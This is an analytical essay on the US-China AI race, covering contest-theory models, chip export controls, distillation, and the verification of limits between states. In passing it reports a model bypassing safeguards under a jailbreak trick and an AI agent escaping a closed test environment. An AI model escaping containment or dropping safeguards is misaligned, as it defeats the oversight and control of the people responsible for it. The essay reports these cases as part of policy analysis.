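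*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds luck to a contest between a frontrunner state and a laggard. Each state either pauses to put safety first or races towards superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities. A state that pauses can still win, and it wins safely. A state that races gains the equivalent of 0.15 on the capability scale, but if it wins, both states face a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth nothing if the winner takes everything.

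The table applies their formulas to two views of how bad a catastrophe would be, using the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they illustrate. The percentages in the last two columns are the chance of catastrophe.

| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | Catastrophe as bad as winning is good | Catastrophe three times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | Both race: 15% | Both pause: 0%, or both race: 15% |
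| 0.1 | 73% | Both race: 15% | Both pause: 0%, or both race: 15% |
| 0.2 | 88% | Both race: 15% | Only the laggard races: 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 95% | Only the laggard races: 2.7% | Only the laggard races: 2.7% |

When the states don't fear catastrophe much, a wide enough gap helps because the frontrunner becomes confident enough to pause and the laggard would rarely win by breaking the pause. When they fear it more, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 rules out a mutual pause. At 0.1, a laggard that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning from 27 to 62 per cent, but its expected payoff, after allowing for catastrophe, falls slightly from 0.27 to 0.25. At 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent, and because it has so little to lose, its expected payoff also rises, from 0.12 to 0.15.

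Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. It is fairly harmless when the lead is very long, since at a gap of 0.5 the reckless laggard would cause a catastrophe less than half a per cent of the time. It is more of a problem at moderate gaps. However, the states in this model choose only once. If they could choose again, a frontrunner that saw its rival racing might abandon its pause.

There is little experimental evidence so far on whether people behave like this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent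 chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The results didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the best predictor was the rival's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

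Position also seemed to matter, with participants who were behind choosing Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. But this estimate was only narrowly statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimate instead links a longer lead to more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations shows cause and effect.

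The setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the models hurts every player. Every pair started level, so a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the other. Learning whether a wider gap changes the risks each side takes would require assigning head starts at random, which the experiment did not do.

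## Would widening the US lead over China slow the AI race?

Tighter controls on chip exports would probably slow Chinese AI developers for a few years. They would slow the race only if American developers slowed down too, and there is little sign so far that a lead has made them do so. Much of the pressure on American developers comes from competition with one another, which export controls don't reduce.

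### The case for a longer lead

The fullest recent case for widening the gap is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), which describes two scenarios for that year. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

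Most of the paper is about power. Anthropic wants democracies, and not the Chinese Communist Party, to set the rules for a technology that could automate repression and break into other countries' computer systems. Someone could agree with all of that and still doubt that a longer lead would slow anything. The argument about the race itself makes three separate claims:

- The laggard falls back. Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data they need but lack compute, meaning the advanced chips that train and run AI models.
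- The leader uses the room for safety. When Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground.
- A lead helps negotiation. Talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead.

The first claim could be true without the second, in which case the gap would widen while the frontier advanced as fast as before. Anthropic's safety evidence is also mostly about China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings are reasons to want Chinese labs behind, but they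 don't show that American labs take more care when they are further ahead.

The favourable scenario doesn't involve a slowdown either. In that scenario, American labs are still releasing dramatically better models in 2028, and their lead is still growing. Anthropic expects democracies to use the time this lead gives them to set rules and norms.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in a wider US lead, because its models compete with Chinese ones. In its favourable scenario, Chinese firms win few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the newest model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic has also turned away business. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate as Anthropic's head of national security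 that the company refuses customers anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in restricted regions such as China. Chip sellers have the opposite interest, and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, lobbied for months to loosen the controls.

### What kind of advantage is a chip control?

A Chinese lab that smuggles chips, rents them abroad or buys weaker domestic ones gets less compute for its money. In contest theory, this is a handicap on the laggard's spending. The chips American companies have already installed and the models they have trained are a head start. As shown earlier, a handicap lowers both sides' effort, while a modest head start in a lottery contest lowers only the leader's.

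Controls can also work as a cap, because a licence limits how many chips a buyer can get, whatever the price. To compare the three, suppose both countries value winning at 100, compete in a lottery contest and normally get one unit of compute for each unit of spending.

| | US spending | Chinese spending | US compute | Chinese compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advantage | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
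| Chinese money buys half as much | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Chinese money buys a quarter as much | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| China can get at most 10 units | 21.6 | 10 | 21.6 | 10 |
| US already owns 10 units | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The United States responds only to how much compute China ends up with, regardless of whether a high price or a cap limits it. American spending falls by only 11 per cent when Chinese compute falls by 56 per cent. The response is much stronger in an all-pay auction, where halving what Chinese money buys halves average spending on both sides.

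The cap leaves China more to spend than the price does. China keeps 15 units that it would otherwise have put into the contest, and it can invest them in making its own chips.

A stock of models may not stay a simple head start either. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their successors, so that an advantage in compute compounds into better algorithms. Existing models would then multiply the value of the leader's later spending, which has the same effect as handicapping its rival. The rival would have more reason to give up than if it faced only a fixed head start.

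### The rules in December 2026

The United States first restricted these chips in 2022, later tightened the rules, then partly loosened them. In January 2026 it began considering, case by case, licences for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's best. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

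By then Beijing was keeping most of the H200s out. About 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the same pattern in August, when domestic chips were already taking over the market. China, the laggard, was adding to its own handicap so that it would depend less on the US later.

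Washington meanwhile closed a large loophole in export law, which had covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

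"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a lab needs to train a frontier model. Officials will judge each application separately, so the rule isn't a ban. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence.

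The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. The firm expects that Chinese labs may move training back to China and run their finished models overseas.

### A wide compute gap and a narrow model gap

The US lead in chips is very large. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, China's other chipmakers, and foreign chips in Chinese hands. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, about as much as in one or two of the largest American data centres. Anthropic's paper also includes an estimate that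 the United States would have 11 times as much compute available as China if Washington tightened its controls.

The gap in models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an American model from Amazon, was 177 days behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Willison reported that it scored 55 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of models from OpenAI and Google at 53.

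China lags further in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July test in which the British and American governments gave the earlier Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent software flaws to exploit. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

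These figures only approximate the national gap, because they compare open models with closed ones and both countries' labs may have better models that they have not released. But if the lead is between three and seven months, reaching Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would make it about two to eight times as long.

The US's large advantage in compute has so far given it a lead of only a few months in models. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese labs have stayed close through more efficient designs, smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), while US chip controls were in force.

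The controls may still have worked. Chhabra argues that China's position should be compared with where it would be without them, and people in a position to know think it would be closer to the US. Executives at Chinese labs name compute as their main constraint. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had outrun its computing capacity. So the controls do seem to hold the laggard back. It is too early to know whether closing the remaining loopholes would stretch the lead to a year or more, because the rule on remote access is only weeks old.

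### Have American developers slowed down while ahead?

There is no sign of a slowdown in US spending. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026. That averages more than $160 billion each, about twice what Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, planned $53 billion over three years. Much of the American money pays for serving customers, and nobody knows how much more these companies would have spent if China were level with the US. The theory predicts less effort than there would have been without the lead, so effort could still rise. Still, most people who hope a lead will let the US relax don't have in mind a US that outspends China this heavily and keeps accelerating.

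The best example of a lead used for safety is Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. As a result, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had already released an equally capable model, attackers would have had the same tool, and the defenders' head start would have helped much less.

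But this delayed only the release, and only briefly. A public version with heavy safeguards, Fable 5, followed within months. In June the US government ordered the company to get licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. By October it was selling Fable 5.1. Neither the company's caution nor the government's order appears to have slowed work on the next model.

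US policy has moved towards speed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that President Trump cancelled safety reporting requirements for AI companies at the start of his term, when American labs were ahead. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, has since argued that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that may not do what people intend.

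A supporter of the longer lead can answer that these officials acted this way because China was close, and that a two-year lead would remove the excuse. That is possible, and no study has compared American safety work at different sizes of lead. But Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race also gives an excuse to labs that would neglect safety anyway, and labs can use that excuse without measuring the gap accurately.

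A more serious difficulty is that export controls handicap Chinese labs but not the leading American labs, which are each other's closest rivals. On the October index, Anthropic's best model was 5 points ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. If every Chinese lab closed tomorrow, these three companies would still be competing closely, and everything Anthropic writes about the pressure to skip precautions would still apply to them.

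A national lead could still help by letting the US government impose the same safety requirements on every American lab without worrying that China would overtake them all. This is the most persuasive version of the second claim, but it works only if the government wants to regulate, and having a lead doesn't make it want to.

A longer lead makes the leader more careful in only one of the two formal models compared earlier, the one with a finish line, which is another reason for doubt. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and calls the competition an ongoing contest for advantage. But it also writes of locking in a lead before transformative AI arrives, which sounds more like a finish. The models give more reason to expect caution if the second description is right.

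### Chinese chipmaking

Cutting off a customer gives it a reason to make its own supplies. Chan reports that Chinese firms supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000 of its own chips. Chan attributes the acceleration to the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and Chinese chipmaking, and to the broader US controls of 2022 and 2023.

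Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, through programmes such as Made in China 2025, and that China still can't make enough good ones. Both accounts can be true, because China wanted its own chip industry anyway and the controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from it. The market share is also a poor measure of progress, because a domestic supplier gains share automatically when either the US or the Chinese government keeps foreign chips out.

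China's main obstacle is manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and China can't buy them. Chinese factories have to get similar results from older equipment, at higher cost and with more defective chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

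So the controls may slow China's AI now and strengthen its chip industry later, as Chan concludes. How much the later effect matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. Anthropic expects it by 2028, before China could plausibly catch up in chips. Someone who expects it in the late 2030s has more reason to worry that the United States is using up its advantage too early.

### Copying and open weights

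Ideas are much harder to contain than chips. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release itself revealed the crucial fact that the approach worked, so racing ahead can also speed up competitors. Competitors get more direct help from distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to three Chinese labs.

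Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last, such as the one in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which rests on factories and practical know-how. This favours controlling chips and chipmaking machines over trying to keep algorithms secret. Anthropic adds that distillation also takes compute, so a lab short of chips can do less of it.

Stopping the copying would lengthen the US lead, but it could also intensify the race. We can model the copying by extending the earlier lottery contest, in which Chinese money buys half as much compute, so that a share of the American score leaks to China and adds to the Chinese score.

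| Share of the American score that leaks | Spending by each side | American chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2 | 67% |
| One fifth | 17.3 | 59% |
| One half | 12.5 | 50% |

With a leak, every unit the leader adds also strengthens its rival, so the leader gains less from racing. The laggard gets part of its score without spending and has less to gain from its own spending. Closing a leak of one half raises spending on both sides by more than three-quarters. Patents encourage inventors in the same way, by stopping others from copying them. A policy that combines chip controls with measures against distillation, as Anthropic's does, may therefore raise effort in one way and lower it in another.

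Chip controls may also have encouraged China to give its models away. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* links the controls to China's focus on spreading cheap open-weight models that come close to the frontier. If a company short of chips releases a model's weights, anyone with a data centre can run the model on their own chips. Open weights are also Anthropic's biggest worry about Chinese releases, because users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs were starting to withhold the weights of their best models, but Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model.

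### A rival that feels threatened

The discouragement effect depends on China wanting the prize no more after the controls than before. A small increase in how much China wants it is enough to undo the effect. In the example where Chinese money buys half as much compute, total spending falls from 50 to 44.4. If the controls also persuade Beijing that winning is worth about 15 per cent more than it thought, the total returns to 50, with China spending about 27 and the United States 23. China still ends up with little more than half its original compute, so the controls widen the US lead without slowing the race.

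Arbel and Tokson describe how this could happen. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and responds by investing more, which leaves both less secure. In the worst case, a country that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon might attack first. That danger grows as the policy succeeds, because a growing lead of two years might threaten the rival's survival, while a lead of a few months does not.

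China can also retaliate without building better models. Rhodium Group points to China's control over critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, which American makers of robots and other devices depend on.

How much further the controls could provoke Beijing is uncertain, since Anthropic describes it as already highly motivated to lead in AI. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put useful AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than build human-level AI, and that they have responded to the controls by pushing for self-sufficiency in chips. Some Chinese labs do aim for human-level AI, and the founder of one, Zhipu AI, restated that goal to employees in July. But a government that cares less about the frontier is less likely to gamble everything on reaching it, and it gives American labs less reason to hurry.

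### Bargaining from in front

Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the US leverage over China on AI governance and trade. The licences to sell H200 chips to China were a small test of that leverage. President Trump said he would allow the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and Beijing then blocked most of the imports. Access to American chips gives the US less leverage if China is determined to do without them.

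Shared danger may give the US and China a better reason to talk. Rhodium Group sees both countries moving gradually towards common rules on releasing frontier models, because both fear AI that can attack computer systems at scale. It expects China to have a model comparable to Mythos within months. If so, the narrow gap helps make talks possible, since each side will soon have AI that the other wants it to restrain. A laggard that is far behind may also see little to lose by breaking an agreement, as happened at moderate gaps in the earlier model of a frontrunner and a laggard.

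A long lead has one clear advantage in negotiation, which is that the United States could offer to pause first and still be ahead if China didn't stop. Suppose American labs paused for six months while China carried on at its present pace. They would finish the pause ahead if they had started with a 12-month lead, but behind if their lead had been three months. Washington would still have to be willing to give up part of its lead.

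## Can any state design the contest between states?

No state fits the designer's role in contest theory. The United States can make Chinese spending count for less, but it is racing too, and it has repeatedly changed its chip rules. An international body could be neutral, but the two leading countries have not given any such body power over their developers.

The theory assumes a designer who does not compete, sets the rules before anyone spends, keeps to them, knows how strong the contestants are and controls how effort turns into score. Four candidates meet these conditions unevenly:

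| Condition | United States | China | Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines | International body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not compete | No | No | Mostly true | True, but its members compete |
| Sets the rules first | No, the race had begun | No | No | Has no rules to set |
| Keeps to the rules | Poor record | Can change import approvals at will | Often follows American pressure | Only while its members agree |
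| Knows the contestants' strengths | Partly | Partly | Knows its sales, not what labs do with them | Only if it can inspect |
| Controls how effort counts | Partly, for China | At home, and abroad through raw materials | For both sides, if the suppliers act together | No |

The United States is openly trying to win the contest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration wrote that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (the plan is reviewed in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). The United States also has more influence over the contest than anyone else. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, it had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of the chips that train and run AI) in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent.

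A state designing the contest would have limited information. Segal notes that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, and a government knows even less about foreign labs. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A designer who misjudges the gap between competitors can set a handicap that does more harm than good, especially when luck has little effect on the outcome.

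The supplier countries come closest to being a referee. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make machines, memory and chips that both American and Chinese developers need, so their governments could in principle handicap both sides. But these governments depend on the United States for their security, and the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China in 2023 under American pressure. Segal also counts Japan, South Korea and the European Union among the middle powers that want an advantage in some part of the AI industry.

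The Secretary-General called for a global system at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The United States had already announced its "rejection of global governance" at a summit in India that February (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

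### When a contestant sets the handicap

A designer who only wants a calmer race would judge a handicap by how much it reduces spending, but a contestant would also consider how much the handicap hurts its rival.

In the earlier example, two countries each value winning at 100 and compete in a lottery contest. Controls that halve what Chinese money buys lower each country's racing spending from 25 to 22.2, so a disinterested designer would pay up to the combined saving of 5.6 for them. The United States would pay up to 19.4. Of that, 16.7 comes from its better chance of winning, and China loses the same amount from its worse chance. If the controls cost between 5.6 and 19.4, the United States gains by imposing them even though total spending, including their cost, rises.

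The cost includes enforcement and lost chip sales, and it should count as racing effort because the United States pays it to win. China can also pay to cancel the advantage, either by rebuilding its own supply so that its money buys as much as before, or by making American money buy half as much too. In the table, each of these measures costs 10.

| Measures taken | Racing spending, each side | Total spending, with measures | US compute | Chinese compute | US payoff | Chinese payoff |
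| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| US controls | 22.2 | 54.4 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 34.4 | 11.1 |
| US controls, China rebuilds its supply | 25 | 70 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| US controls, China retaliates | 25 | 70 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 15 |

China gains from either response, since its payoff rises from 11.1 to 15. If China could only rebuild and the United States foresaw this, the United States would leave the controls off and keep its payoff of 25. It would still impose them if it expected the new supply to arrive after the race ended, which is roughly what supporters of chip controls are betting on.

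Rebuilding returns AI development to its original speed, whereas retaliation halves the compute on both sides. Mutual handicaps are therefore wasteful, but they slow the technology.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a more dangerous version, in which countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They doubt this would be stable. Each side would have to see what the other was building, and each project would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing its models but weak enough to let rival governments look in and interfere.

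China has responded to American export controls with its own. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. In September 2025 Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and in October Beijing announced sweeping export licensing for rare earths. Both governments suspended the two 2025 measures in November, after Trump and Xi met. Each government could put pressure on the other, which suggests that neither is designing the contest.

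### Strength that contestants build themselves

Much of the advantage in this race comes from earlier rounds. In *Endogenous strength in conflicts* (2013), Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón model a two-stage contest in which the result of the first stage determines each side's strength in the second. An early win is then worth more than its own prize, as in the earlier example where the first winner's effort counted triple. AI models that help build their successors could create a similar bonus without anyone announcing it.

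Countries can also buy strength directly, by building factories, power stations and research tools. Suppose that each side first invests in strength, and its later spending counts in proportion to that investment. If the rival has invested 25, a country that invests s can expect the later contest to be worth

100 × s² / (s + 25)².

This is never more than s, and it equals s when s is 25 (or zero). When both sides invest 25, neither can do better by changing its plan. They then spend another 25 each in the contest, for a total of 100, which is the full value of the prize and twice what they would spend if their strengths were fixed. This is an extreme case, because strength here depends only on new investment and a country that makes none can't compete. But anyone who measured only the second stage would find spending of 50, the same as with fixed strengths, and miss the 50 invested beforehand.

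### Chip controls as a promise

A handicap changes a rival's plans only if the rival expects it to last. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for chip exports, which the Trump administration rescinded in May before most of them took effect.

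In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia made for China, and in July it agreed to let them resume. That month it also published the Action Plan, which called for export controls as an essential tool for protecting American AI, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. The 2026 licences followed, and then the November rule on remote access tightened the controls again.

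Each change had its reasons. Chips improve, companies find loopholes, and a trade negotiator wants something to offer. But together the changes give Beijing little reason to treat any American chip rule, strict or lenient, as permanent.

A laggard that expects a handicap to end may delay its spending. Suppose a Chinese lab's money buys half as much compute this year as it would without controls, and compute that arrives a year late is worth 30 per cent less. Each unit of money spent now brings half a unit of compute. Waiting a year brings the equivalent of 0.7 units if the controls end and 0.35 if they don't, so the lab should wait if it thinks the controls have more than a 43 per cent chance of ending. Its spending would fall this year and jump the next, and an observer could mistake the delay for discouragement.

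Preparation, by contrast, depends on expecting the controls to stay. In the table above, rebuilding its own supply costs China 10 and is worth 13.9 if the controls stay, but nothing if they go. China should therefore rebuild only if it thinks the controls have more than a 72 per cent chance of staying. Selling China chips could in theory weaken its drive for self-sufficiency, as supporters of the sales hope, but only if Beijing expects the sales to continue.

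Beijing has mostly prepared to lose access to US chips again. It held back large imports of the H200 even after Washington had started to license them. A buyer that expected to be cut off would do this, but so would a government that wanted its own chip industry regardless, so we can't tell from the imports alone how much Washington's reversals mattered.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress as well as the Bureau of Industry and Security to close the gaps in the controls. A law would be harder to reverse than a regulation, which would help the United States commit to the controls but make it harder to offer to relax them in a negotiation.

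### Rules for every lab

At home, Washington is much closer to the textbook designer, because it does not compete with American labs and Congress can bind them all. But its race with other countries limits what it asks of them. Newsday (2026) reported that in May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on vetting advanced models because he feared it could weaken America's technological edge. Participation is voluntary under the order he signed in June. It lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

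The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they accepted:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into other systems.
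- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling firms to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Chinese developers did not sign it. Gan adds that even the regular meetings it provides for, at which the companies will set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns, an obstacle that a government could remove but the labs can't.

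Some of the same companies have since discussed limits on capability itself. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected labs to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). In November he proposed that labs adopt common limits, and that each lab cross a limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. He suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, with lower scores meaning better prediction.

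Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. They argued that limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but that labs should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and they cite OpenAI's decision in September to pause the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

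Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete pacing system would have to make up for them. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so labs could respect the limit while putting more effort into that stage.

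Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave the same way, a perfectly enforced cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and labs under a cap would have more reason to improve whatever the cap did not restrict.

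Publishing the figures also has a drawback. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that competitors now have a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The earlier models of AI races suggest that this knowledge is more likely to make the race safer if labs can respond to it.

### What a limit between states would have to verify

A limit that only labs adopt leaves governments free to race. Altman and Brockman acknowledge in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A rule between states would also have to still work if some states secretly broke it.

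The lottery contest illustrates how much checking this takes. Suppose the two countries, which would otherwise spend 25 each for an expected payoff of 25, agree to spend no more than 10 each. Each still wins half the time, so its expected payoff rises to 40. But a country that secretly spends 21.6 wins 68 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 46.8. If inspectors catch it in time, the agreement ends and both countries go back to spending 25 each. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile if the chance of detection exceeds 31 per cent.

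| Agreed limit on spending | Payoff if both comply | Payoff from undetected cheating | Detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 30.6 | 10% |
| 10 | 40 | 46.8 | 31% |
| 5 | 45 | 60.3 | 43% |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 57% |

Stricter limits are better for both countries but need better inspection, because a small violation gains more against a rival that is spending little. When verification is weak, a modest limit may therefore last longer than an ambitious one. The percentages assume that inspectors act before the cheating country has gained anything. If a few months of undetected work could decide the race, no later penalty would deter cheating.

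Chips are the easiest thing to count. Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher note, so large projects are hard to hide for now. Sales records could show where the chips went, and IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security track sales of American chips. But those records miss smuggled chips and the ones China makes for itself. To the extent that export controls push China towards its own chips, they make a future agreement harder to verify.

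Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for deliberately pacing AI research done by AI. IFP proposes a narrow meaning for "pacing". Governments would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research, and a lab that crossed one would have incentives to shift people and computing power to serving customers or making AI safer. This would cost less than a general halt but would be harder to check, because the same data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day.

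Inspectors enforcing a perplexity limit would need access to the raw model, which is one of a lab's most valuable secrets, and test texts that the lab had never seen. They would also have to be sure that the lab had no better model elsewhere.

The tools for this are still at an early stage. IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the industry to set up a consortium to develop prototypes, provide hardware for testing them and coordinate construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also suggests using the existing AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare for verification. Barnett and Scher go further. They want countries to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier development everywhere, even if those countries don't yet agree that a halt is necessary.

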